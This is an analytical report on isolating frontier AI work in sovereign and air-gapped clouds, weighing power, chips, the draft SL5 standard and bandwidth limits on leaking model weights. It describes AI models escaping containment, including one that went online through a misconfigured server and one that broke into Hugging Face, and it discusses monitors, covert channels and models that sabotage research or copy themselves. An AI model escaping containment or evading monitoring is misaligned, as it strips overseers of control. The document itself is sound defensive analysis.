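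AWS correctly argues that an American president can't create new law or contradict the CLOUD Act by executive action, but this doesn't address this fear. The sanctions and the Anthropic order both relied on powers the government claimed under existing law, and neither involved a demand for data. A similar order could forbid Amazon to supply a particular customer or a whole country.

If the order only stopped traffic between the continents, the AWS region might well keep running, since its identity system, staff and internet connections are in Europe. If the order told Amazon to shut the region down, the German directors would have to choose between their owner and their customers, and no network test can show which they would choose. Bleu, Delos and S3NS are in a better position because their owners are European and would want to continue. An air-gapped installation run by its customer is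 in the best position, provided its software licenses don't expire and lock it.

Operating in isolation for years would be much harder. ayedo's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg* reports that Dennis-Kenji Kipker, of the Cyber Intelligence Institute, thinks sovereignty holds up only if a region can keep operating through political escalation, halted supplies or restrictions on software updates. The first missed update would do little harm, but AI now uncovers flaws so quickly that a European team on its own would soon have a great many to find and repair.

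A copy of the source code would help, and Amazon keeps one for its European staff. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to store a backup of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it if necessary. The team would also need the tools that turn the code into working programs, the keys that sign those programs so that machines accept them, and engineers who understand why the code was written as it was. Amazon's region has only EU-resident operators, but redesigning a service is a different job from operating it. A customer could reasonably ask the European staff to build one service from the stored code, fix a serious flaw in it and install the result, with no help from the United States. This test would show far more about the region's independence than disconnecting it from Amazon's network for a few hours.

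Hardware also limits the region's independence. AWS servers depend on Amazon's own Nitro equipment, so the region could run for a while on spare parts but could not easily replace whole generations of machines. A European provider such as Scaleway avoids most of the software problem by running its own cloud, but it still buys AI chips designed in the United States.

### What a lab would gain by keeping its weights there

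A sovereign region would give an American lab very little protection from its own government, which could give orders directly to the lab, as it did to Anthropic, without Amazon's help. The lab might still use the region to serve European customers who want their questions to stay in Europe.

A European lab would gain more from using Bleu or S3NS instead of a region that Amazon or Microsoft owns, because the American government would have a weaker legal route to the weights. A criminal warrant for a model's weights seems fairly unlikely, though, since investigators usually want messages and records. The lab should probably worry more about losing access during a training run, when a sudden stop could waste months of work. It could protect itself by keeping recent checkpoints at another provider, but every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

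None of this would do much to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. The AWS region is connected to the internet, and anyone can open an account. The AI models AWS offers there include open-weight ones, whose files are already public, so running those doesn't test whether the region can keep a model secret.

An air-gapped installation that the lab owned and ran itself would protect best against both theft and a cut-off. The lab could freeze the software around a finished model and keep running it for years on aging machines, patching only the few parts that outsiders can reach. Training would be harder to sustain, because each new frontier model tends to need newer chips and new software for those chips. A lab cut off from American suppliers could keep its current model but be unable to train a competitive successor.

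## Whether isolated regions can have enough power and chips

Nobody has publicly shown an isolated region with enough power and chips to train a frontier model. In November 2025, Amazon announced an expansion, costing up to $50 billion, that would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity to its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. That total is more than the largest AI data centers now have, at about one gigawatt each, but Amazon would divide it among several regions, and some of it would not be air-gapped. The leading ordinary data centers will also have grown a great deal before Amazon finishes.

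### How far 1.3 gigawatts goes

Companies describe AI data centers in megawatts because the supply of electricity limits how many chips a site can run. The research group Epoch AI estimates each site's power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, was first in September and has about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

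Amazon has not said how it will divide its 1.3 gigawatts among GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret. If we assume an equal split, each tier would get about 433 megawatts, less than half of Colossus 2. GovCloud's share would be connected to the internet. Secret and Top Secret would together have about 867 megawatts behind air gaps, but they are separate partitions, so a developer could not combine their capacity for one training run.

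The isolated share may be smaller still. In a machine-made transcript published by Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, two company speakers at the December 2025 AWS conference describe a ten-year program covering four sets of regions, including the ordinary commercial ones. Forrester's *What we saw at AWS re:Invent 2025* gives the same ten years and four destinations, although Amazon's announcement lists only the three government tiers. Splitting the 1,300 megawatts equally among four destinations would leave 325 megawatts for each. Spread evenly over ten years, the whole program would add 130 megawatts a year.

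The power figures may also measure different things. Epoch counts IT power, which runs the computing hardware, and leaves out cooling. Amazon promises "compute capacity" without defining it. If Amazon's figure includes cooling, Epoch's usual allowance for a company of this kind would reduce 1.3 gigawatts to about 1.1 gigawatts of IT power, and each third to about 360 megawatts. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even at the low end of that range, Colossus 2 would be much larger than a third of Amazon's promised capacity.

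The amount of computing a megawatt can support also depends on the chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 170 megawatts of power, or 18 percent as much as Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. An isolated region with plenty of electricity could fall behind in the same way if its chips were old.

### What Amazon has built since the announcement

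Amazon said it would break ground in 2026. It gave no timetable for the spending and promised details of individual sites later, according to TechInformed. It appears not to have named a site or announced a groundbreaking, though work on classified buildings could easily have begun without publicity. On June 30, 2026, Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public sector business, still called the 1.3 gigawatts "the goal", Konkel reported. Forrester expected the first of the new capacity to arrive in 2026 and go to commercial and GovCloud customers, who don't use air-gapped regions.

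In July 2026, AWS began offering its second Secret region to cleared defense contractors, according to *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors* (Mitchell, 2026). The US nuclear weapons agency also announced a cloud environment with AWS for secret nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026). It will hold the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to use AI in science. These steps widen the range of secret work AWS can take on, but they are weak evidence of how many AI chips it has installed.

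Amazon gave a firmer number in August 2026, when it said that it and Nvidia plan to build what they call AI factories for the US government, with 100,000 GPUs for work at Impact Level 6 and above, meaning Secret or higher. This capacity would have to be isolated. If each chip needed two to three kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, together they would need 200 to 300 megawatts. That is enough for serious training, but only about a quarter of Colossus 2's power.

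In its announcement, Amazon did not say whether these chips are part of the 1.3-gigawatt plan or an addition to it. The chips could also be spread across several sites. AWS uses "AI factory" to mean equipment that it installs and manages in a customer's own data center, and intelligence agencies and the military might each want one.

According to the same announcement, AWS will add 2 million Nvidia GPUs across its worldwide business in 2027 and 2028, 20 times as many as it plans for classified work. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) lists the models as Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra, so the order covers Nvidia's next generation as well as its current one.

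Government customers can reserve far less for themselves today. Since June 2026, they have been able to book AI servers in GovCloud for up to six months, in clusters of one to 64 machines, according to AWS (2026). At eight GPUs per machine, the largest cluster has 512 GPUs, which would suit fine-tuning or a small model. A large customer could presumably negotiate for more, but a frontier developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips.

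### Why a regional total can mislead

A training run needs most of its chips close together. Each group of chips processes its own share of the data or holds its own part of the model. The chips then combine their results before starting the next step, and may repeat this every few seconds for months. If some chips are far away or on slow connections, the others have to wait for them.

An AWS server with eight Blackwell Ultra chips has a network connection of 6.4 terabits per second, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the US East* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 chips would have 12,500 such servers, with a combined capacity of 80,000 terabits per second. The servers would rarely all use their full speed at once, but no ordinary long-distance line could carry close to that much traffic.

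Distance also adds delay. AWS's two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart, so a signal takes at least eight thousandths of a second to travel between them through optical fiber, while chips in one building can exchange data in millionths of a second. This delay makes the two regions poorly suited to training one model together.

The AWS speakers said the new capacity would go into existing regions. If Amazon split a 433-megawatt share evenly between a tier's two regions, and each region had three sites, each site would get about 72 megawatts. The announced total would be the same if Amazon put the whole share in one place, which would create a large training cluster.

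Engineers can train a model across several sites by having each site work alone for longer between updates and send smaller ones. This would ease the problem for an isolated region, but the links between its sites would need their own protection. The draft SL5 standard would also require each weight enclave to stay within one facility.

Totals for ordinary data centers can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. A company may also divide a site among many jobs. A frontier run might therefore use only part of Colossus 2, so an isolated cluster would not have to match the whole site to be useful.

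### Classified supercomputers and Army bases

The US government already owns some very large isolated computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons on a classified network. It uses about 30 megawatts and has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly equal on paper to an Nvidia H100 for AI work. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s the following month, and El Capitan would have about 4 percent of that. Intelligence agencies may have larger secret machines, but a hidden cluster the size of Colossus 2 seems unlikely because its power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to miss from above.

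CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading labs, announced a partnership in July 2026 with the defense contractor Leidos to bring its cloud into classified facilities, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). CoreWeave would supply the AI platform, and Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. The platform would run in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the secure rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Such a system would normally be cut off from the internet, but a room's accreditation doesn't by itself prove that every computer in it is air-gapped. The partnership matters to AI developers mainly because CoreWeave, unlike most defense contractors, has experience with large GPU clusters.

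The U.S. Army is offering developers land in exchange for computing capacity. It has conditionally chosen the investment firm Carlyle to develop 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne to develop 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion, according to 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the Financial Times. The developers would pay for everything but would not have to buy the land. The Fort Bliss site should start operating in the 2027 fiscal year and the Dugway site in 2029.

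Being on a base would not by itself isolate either project. The Army wants sites that combine commercial computing, the processing of sensitive military data, and their own energy supply. It could isolate the military part, but the commercial part would need an internet connection to serve its customers. The budgets also suggest that the sites would be modest by frontier standards. At the cost per megawatt of recent AI data centers, $2 billion would pay for roughly 50 to 60 megawatts including chips, or much more if tenants supplied their own chips.

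In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for nine more bases, this time with 25-year leases. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the Army prefers commercial data centers built together with power plants and will reject proposals for data centers alone. If the public grid fails, a site must have power again within an hour and keep it for at least 14 days. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027. These would be ordinary commercial data centers unless a later contract required otherwise.

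The bases could still help a developer that wanted to isolate its own cluster. They have guards, controlled entrances and plenty of land, and a private power plant avoids a long wait for a grid connection. Local opposition is a growing obstacle elsewhere. Cook cites an August poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. Bases might face that opposition too, especially Fort Bliss, where water is very scarce. The Army wants the developer there to consider offsetting its water use with new wells for a desalination plant.

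Europe has much less computing capacity that could be isolated. The only European site in Epoch's June list, which is incomplete, is at Sines in Portugal, where the British company Nscale has a data center for Microsoft. Sines isn't a sovereign region. It had about 32,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026, or 4 percent of the record at the end of May, and Epoch expected about 470,000 by September 2027. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in its European Sovereign Cloud by 2040, but that has to pay for every kind of cloud service. Even if Amazon spent all of it on AI at American prices, it would buy less than 300 megawatts.

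### What it costs to keep chips apart

Amazon's government plan would cost about $38 billion per gigawatt. According to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites Epoch, New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. The government plan is about a fifth more expensive per gigawatt, but isolation may not be the reason, because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which probably cost Amazon less than Nvidia's. Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, also costs about $38 billion per gigawatt according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, so the difference is within the normal range for AI data centers.

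A site built to the draft SL5 standard would cost more to construct because it needs shielding and builders with security clearances. But most of the money in an AI data center goes to chips and servers. If they took two-thirds of the budget, a 50% increase in the cost of the building would raise the total by a sixth. At a site like New Carlisle, that would be about $6 billion, which a leading developer could conceivably pay.

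Idle chips could cost more than the shielding. An ordinary cloud can rent the same machine to different customers at different times, but in a classified region only approved customers can use spare chips. The operator also can't easily move equipment that has held classified data back to a commercial building. A 433-megawatt share would cost nearly $17 billion at the plan's average price. If Amazon spread that evenly over five years, each 10% of capacity left idle would waste about $330 million a year.

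Amazon also gives up other business when it sets capacity aside for isolated regions. In July 2026, AWS had $496 billion in unfulfilled contracts and planned to double its power capacity by the end of 2027 (Chen, 2026, *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*). With so many customers waiting, Amazon could probably have rented out every chip in an isolated region elsewhere, so it has good reason to build for the government only as fast as agencies commit to paying.

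A frontier developer would waste less computing capacity than an agency would, because it could keep the chips busy with training and experiments. But it couldn't use chips in an air-gapped data center to answer customers' questions between large training runs, as it can in an ordinary one. It would need to plan its research carefully to fill those gaps, and pay for a second set of chips to serve the public.

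New chips may also arrive late. AWS began offering Nvidia's B200 in Northern Virginia on July 23, 2025 (*Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)*, 2025). The chip reached GovCloud's western region more than nine months later, on May 6, 2026 (AWS, 2026). But the newer B300 was available in GovCloud's eastern region before Northern Virginia, so a government region can evidently get new chips early when Amazon makes it a priority. These examples don't show how long the Secret and Top Secret regions wait, because GovCloud's equipment doesn't need the same approvals.

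### How quickly the target moves

Delays leave an isolated site further behind because frontier data centers are growing so quickly. Epoch estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 80,000 H100 equivalents that month to about 760,000 in May 2026. If this trend continued, an isolated site designed to match the current record would have less than a tenth of the record capacity when it opened two years later.

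The largest projects now under way are several times the size of one of Amazon's three hypothetical shares:

| Data center | User | Planned IT power | Completion | Multiple of a 433 MW share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 | 5.2 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 | 4.4 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 | 4.0 |
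| Meta Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 | 3.8 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,531 MW | 2027 | 3.5 |

Computing capacity is growing faster than power because newer chips do more with each megawatt, which helps small sites as well as large ones. Epoch expects Hyperion to have about 3.7 million H100 equivalents in 2028. With equally efficient chips, 433 megawatts in one place would provide nearly a million, close to the capacity of Colossus 2 in 2026. Amazon's plan could therefore produce an isolated cluster able to train a model like today's best, if Amazon put a full share at one site and filled it with new chips.

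Such a cluster would probably not be enough for the best models of 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had earlier projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents if trends continued. At Hyperion's efficiency, that would take about 1.1 gigawatts, or most of the capacity in Amazon's government plan concentrated at one site. Better training methods might reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability, but the leading labs would have those methods too, along with more chips.

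An agency that wants a capable model under its own control might accept being a year or two behind, but a company competing at the frontier would not. The company would do better to isolate one of its own large sites from the start than to wait for a government region to grow. Amazon built quickly for a single customer at New Carlisle, where Epoch recorded no computing capacity in May 2025 and about 690,000 H100 equivalents by March 2026. Isolation would slow such a project, but the site would have a customer ready to use nearly all of its chips.

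## Whether a frontier model can be trained without an outside connection

A developer that isolated one of its own large sites would have the chips but would have to train a model there without the internet. Pretraining, the long first stage, needs very little from outside once the data has arrived. The later stages are harder to run offline because models now learn by practicing with software tools and websites, and researchers constantly change the code.

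The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 contains the most useful public design for such a site, but it is only version 0.1 and leaves some of the most important numbers blank.

### A network inside a network

Thiergart and colleagues begin with an air-gapped network, the SL5 Network, which is big enough for almost all of a lab's work on its most sensitive models. Researchers write code, test ideas and study results there. The network can include several data centers and offices, joined by encrypted lines, and every location must follow the same rules.

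The weight enclaves are inside this network. All work that needs direct access to a protected model's weights happens there, including research into how the model works internally. Less dangerous models stay outside.

The enclaves ban unsigned and interactive code, but the rest of the SL5 Network doesn't. Researchers there can run code that nobody has fully reviewed. AI models can also run such code, on confined machines with few permissions.

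Hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how fast data can leave. A frontier model is enormous and most of its useful outputs are small, so a slow enough line can carry the outputs while ensuring that stealing the model would take months, even if nobody noticed. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the lab needs, and that a lab would otherwise need different controls. Anything too big for the line has to travel on encrypted drives.

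### Bringing in the data

A training set of 30 trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, takes up 120 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large hard drives. A one-way device passing data into the network at 10 gigabits a second would transfer it in about 27 hours. The enclave's speed limit wouldn't slow this down, because it applies only to data going out.

Video takes much longer to transfer. Ten million hours encoded at 2 megabits a second would take 83 days on the same device, though the developer could use several devices or bring the data in by truck.

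Checking the data is harder than moving it. The screening in the draft's staging area has to cover prompts, code and configuration files as well as training text. Thiergart and colleagues want stricter thresholds for the riskiest material, such as training data and code for the lab's own infrastructure. A small screening model with a billion weights could read all 30 trillion tokens in about two days on 1,000 modern AI chips.

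Human reviewers can't keep up with everything the screening model would flag. If it flagged one token in 10,000, they would have 3 billion tokens to read, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing only a sample, as the draft allows, would show how well the screening works but leave most of the flagged material unread.

A developer can still train offline by collecting most of its text before the run begins and starting to screen it months ahead. A skilled attacker's material might pass the screening, but that risk also exists at a data center with an internet connection.

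### Pretraining behind a speed limit

Pretraining suits an enclave well because the huge amounts of data that the chips send one another stay within the facility, and checkpoints can stay there too.

Engineers outside the enclave still need to know how the run is going, and even routine reports use bandwidth. If 100,000 chips each sent 100 bytes of readings every ten seconds, the total would be 8 megabits a second. Software in the enclave would have to combine the readings and send out a summary.

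Thiergart and colleagues don't set a speed limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attackers a lab expects. The figures here are only illustrations. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending it out at 1 megabit a second would take about 93 days. The table gives the time at other speeds, and how many tokens of answers the same line could carry, at four bytes per token.

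| Outbound limit | Time to leak the model | Answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 270 million tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 2.7 billion tokens |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 27 billion tokens |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 2.7 trillion tokens |

At 1 megabit a second, the line carries 31,250 tokens a second, enough for more than 5,000 people to read continuously. A lab's own staff could question the model as much as they liked, but a public service with hundreds of millions of users would need a far faster line.

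A speed limit also gives the defenders time to react. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring detected worrying activity. In that time, a thief could copy the whole trillion-weight model twice on a 10-gigabit line, but only about 0.02 percent of it on a 1-megabit line.

The thief could shrink the model first. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would cut the 93 days to 46, probably with some loss of quality. A lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

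The model's answers are also worth stealing, because a rival could use them to train an imitation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists this technique, called distillation, among the attacks specific to AI. The 1-megabit line could carry 250 billion tokens of answers in 93 days. A speed limit applies equally to stolen and legitimate answers, so Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to watch for unusual traffic and hidden messages, and to test regularly whether they can smuggle data out themselves.

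### Agents that practice with tools

After pretraining, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the graded results. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models improved through later training alone. An isolated site that could handle only pretraining would therefore be of limited use to a frontier lab.

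SemiAnalysis adds that reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks. Unlike pretraining text, some of these tasks would have to arrive during the run, so slow screening could delay training. A developer could reduce the problem by creating more of its tasks inside the network.

The draft's rule on signed code causes a more awkward problem. An agent learning to program runs code it has just written, which nobody has tested or signed, so that code can't run in the enclave. The model has to stay inside while the machines it practices on sit outside, and every command it sends them uses up some of the outbound limit.

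The volume of outgoing data could be very large, since OpenAI trains agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, according to The Decoder. If 200,000 agents each produced 20 tokens a second, together they would need 128 megabits a second, enough to leak a trillion-weight model in about 17 hours. The lab could reduce this by keeping the agents' reasoning in the enclave and sending out only their commands. If commands made up a tenth of the tokens, the lab would need about 13 megabits a second, and the model would take a week to leak.

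A week is much less protection than 93 days, but the practice machines would still be inside the air gap. The thief would therefore need a second way out. The lab could also put those machines in their own closed section and tightly limit what leaves it. Reinforcement learning is probably possible under the draft, but it needs either a looser limit on the enclave or an extra layer around the practice machines.

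Many agents also have to learn to use the web. 程 (2026) points out in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* that without any web tasks, training would differ too much from the work the model will do later. OpenAI has instead collected and indexed a large number of real web pages, and its models search and browse this stored copy.

A model can practice reading and searching on stored web pages, but it can't use them to place an order or send a message. For those tasks, a developer needs working imitations of websites. WebArena, an independent research project, supplies a shop, a forum and a code-sharing site that researchers can run on their own machines. It grades an agent by checking, for example, whether the agent created the requested code repository.

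Stored pages also go out of date, and OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT* warns customers that cached pages may still contain malicious instructions. The developer would therefore have to screen each new copy of the web before agents could use it.

### Getting the finished model out

After training and testing, a lab that wants the model only for its own use can keep the final weights in the enclave and query the model over the slow line. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have this case in mind.

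A lab that does want to sell access has to take the weights out of the air-gapped site. It would copy them onto encrypted drives, with two authorized people approving the transfer, and install them in data centers connected to the internet. The weights would then be only as safe as those data centers.

A lab therefore gains more from isolation the longer it keeps its models to itself. If it releases each one a few weeks after training, the air gap protects the weights for only a few months. It would still protect the training methods and any stronger models the lab had decided not to release.

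### Daily experiments and outside software

Much of a lab's research is small experiments rather than large training runs. Under the draft, researchers could run many of these quickly outside the enclaves, on models that don't need the highest protection. But they could no longer open a live session on the frontier model, look into something strange and immediately try a fix.

If testing and signing took a day each time, a bug that needed ten attempts would take two working weeks to fix instead of perhaps an afternoon. Delays during a large run would also be expensive, since 100,000 idle chips at $3 per chip-hour cost $7.2 million a day. A lab would want a faster way to approve urgent fixes, but a faster check is easier for an attacker to get past.

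Training software depends on many outside packages. A lab can keep copies inside its network, as Red Hat's customers do in isolated clouds, but it has to screen every new version. Researchers couldn't look up error messages online or ask a public chatbot about them, so they would need local copies of manuals and papers, and coding assistants that run inside the network. A lab that makes its own AI models could supply the assistants fairly easily.

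Working with colleagues elsewhere would also be less convenient. The draft bans cameras, microphones and video calls in the secure areas, so researchers would have to leave to join a call. These inconveniences would mostly take time and patience, and none would make training impossible. But people would face them every day, and a lab that made them too burdensome could lose researchers to a rival with looser rules.

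### Training across several sites

The largest training runs may need more chips than one site can hold. Under the draft, a lab can have enclaves at several facilities but can't network them directly. That probably rules out splitting a pretraining run across facilities, since the chips have to combine their results every few seconds.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among separate machines. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a small example in which scattered Macs generated attempts at tasks and a central machine trained the model on those attempts. Each Mac had to receive the newest weights and send back its attempts, but the Macs didn't need anything from one another.

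A lab using this method for a frontier model would need an enclave at every site that held the weights, and would have to deliver each new version on drives. A trillion-weight model fits on a single drive, so a courier could deliver a new version each day. Thiergart and colleagues similarly suggest that sites could exchange their training updates by drive once a day, but they call the idea speculative.

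The remote sites would then be working with weights at least several hours old. Pluralis's results are somewhat encouraging. Its training stayed stable even though the model making the attempts differed drastically from the one being trained, and the success rate on unseen problems rose from 29 to 63 percent. But the model was small enough to run on Macs, so the results are weak evidence about a frontier model.

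A fast encrypted line between enclaves would make the courier unnecessary. It could carry a trillion weights in 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. A state that could decrypt the line would get a copy just as quickly, so Thiergart and colleagues list the safety of such lines among their main open questions. For the less sensitive traffic that the draft does allow between sites, they require at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

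AI has made this question harder to answer. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on advances in cryptography after their research uncovered weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the weaknesses affect the kind of encryption a lab would use between sites.

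The findings still bear on the draft's reasoning. Buying from two suppliers protects a lab if one builds its device badly, but it helps much less if both devices use the same cipher and someone finds a mathematical weakness in it. A state could also record the encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, while the model was still worth having. If the weakness affected only how the devices agree on a secret key, the lab could keep the line and deliver the keys by courier.

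A weak cipher could also expose the data on encrypted drives, but a thief would first have to get a drive. Until experts outside the two companies know more, the ban on connecting enclaves looks sensible, even though it could prevent a lab from combining its sites for one large training run.

### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI has already taken a step in this direction, after its models repeatedly reached systems they were not supposed to. One broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on September 20, a research model got out of a restricted training environment by using a badly configured server to get online. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

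OpenAI resumed frontier model training without live internet access. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will keep this rule until it has better safeguards. On October 9, Anthropic similarly cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents offline training as one of several protections. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a research job to halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

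Not long before OpenAI cut its models off from the internet, people at AI labs had called it almost infeasible to isolate AI development that way (Kurfürst, 2026, *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu*, citing TechCrunch). OpenAI's change is a good reason to be skeptical when labs say that stricter isolation is impossible. But OpenAI did the easier part, because it cut off only its models, not the whole data center.

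The data center still has outside connections, which OpenAI uses to collect measurements, keep logs and manage identities, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). Firewalls and permissions are supposed to keep the models away from these connections, but a mistake in the settings can let a model through. In July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that its models had reached the public internet during a test. The models had been told they were offline, and Irregular's staff may well have believed it, but someone had set up the environment wrongly. The same mistake would not have put the models online in an air-gapped building, because it has no line to the internet.

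OpenAI also designed its rule for a different danger. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the company wants to prevent them from acting on outside systems. The draft SL5 standard is mainly meant to keep foreign states out. OpenAI's offline copy of the web would probably do nothing to stop a spy with a stolen employee password.

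OpenAI says full isolation is not yet possible because its experiments need outside services to run and to be monitored. This dependence seems to come from how the company built its systems rather than from an inherent requirement of training. Google's air-gapped cloud and the classified regions run identity, logging and monitoring systems locally. OpenAI could do the same, but it would have to build, update and staff a second set of these services.

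In October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI also found real flaws when it tested the defenses with its strongest models. The company said the models had found no easy way to escape without its monitoring noticing, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

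According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft guidance calls for encryption, strict access controls and "sometimes physical air-gapping". A developer could probably follow that guidance without going much further than OpenAI has.

### How much research would slow down

No AI company appears to have published a measurement of how much isolation slows its research. Aschenbrenner assumed a 10 percent slowdown for the sake of argument. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no overall figure.

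Some of the delays are public. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. The two-week pause and the 11-day pause in September add up to 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year.

That figure is a rough guide to the time lost when a lab tightens security in a hurry, but it is much less useful for estimating the time lost to working in isolation afterward. A lab that designed an isolated site from the start would avoid much of the disruption, but it would lose time every week to screening, signing and carrying drives. Those delays could easily add up to more than 25 days a year, especially if researchers often had to wait for approval.

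OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. This overhead is substantial, but an air gap would neither cause nor remove it. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves among the threats to an SL5 site, so an isolated lab would presumably want similar monitoring.

Supporters of isolation can reply that automated research may need fewer outside links. If AI models do most of the research, fewer people have to log in. The models can read a stored library of papers, write code and run experiments without leaving the SL5 Network. The draft suggests that a protected model in the enclave could write a plan for an experiment and less capable models outside could carry it out. A plan of 2,000 tokens is 64,000 bits, so a 1-megabit line could carry more than a million plans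 a day.

This answers the worry about connections well, but it doesn't solve the problem of approvals. Automated researchers could propose changes to the training code much faster than people could test and sign them. The lab could let other models approve the changes, but it would then be relying on AI to guard against other AI, and Thiergart and colleagues have left specific defenses against untrustworthy models to later versions of the standard. If the lab instead required human approval for everything that runs in an enclave, each improvement to the frontier model's training would have to wait for a person, and the lab would lose some of the speed that automating its research was meant to provide.

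## What frontier models do in isolated regions today

US agencies already have frontier models in air-gapped regions, along with tools for fine-tuning them. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train special versions of their models on classified data. No public account of this work describes anyone training a frontier model from scratch in an isolated region.

### How long models take to arrive

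On May 7, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud. Manson (2024) reported that, according to a senior Microsoft executive, it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. Pentagon officials could not use it until the government accredited it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Eight months later, Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced that the company's OpenAI service, including GPT-4o, was authorized for Top Secret work.

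| Model | Ordinary customers | Isolated system | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Azure Top Secret, May 2024 (awaiting accreditation) | 14 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Azure Top Secret, January 2025 | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | October 2024 | AWS Top Secret, around early 2025 | A few months |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | Los Alamos classified network, August 2025 | 4 months |
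| Gemini, any version | December 2023 | Google's air-gapped product, August 2025 | 20 months |

The delays seem to be shrinking, but the dates in the table don't all mark the same event. GPT-4's delay was 22 months instead of 14 if we count from its release to the authorization of Microsoft's service. Claude's date is approximate because AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* is undated, though it describes plans for "throughout 2025". The Gemini row runs from the first version's release to general availability, which SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported. Agencies could install Gemini behind an air gap from then on, but the announcement doesn't show that any had.

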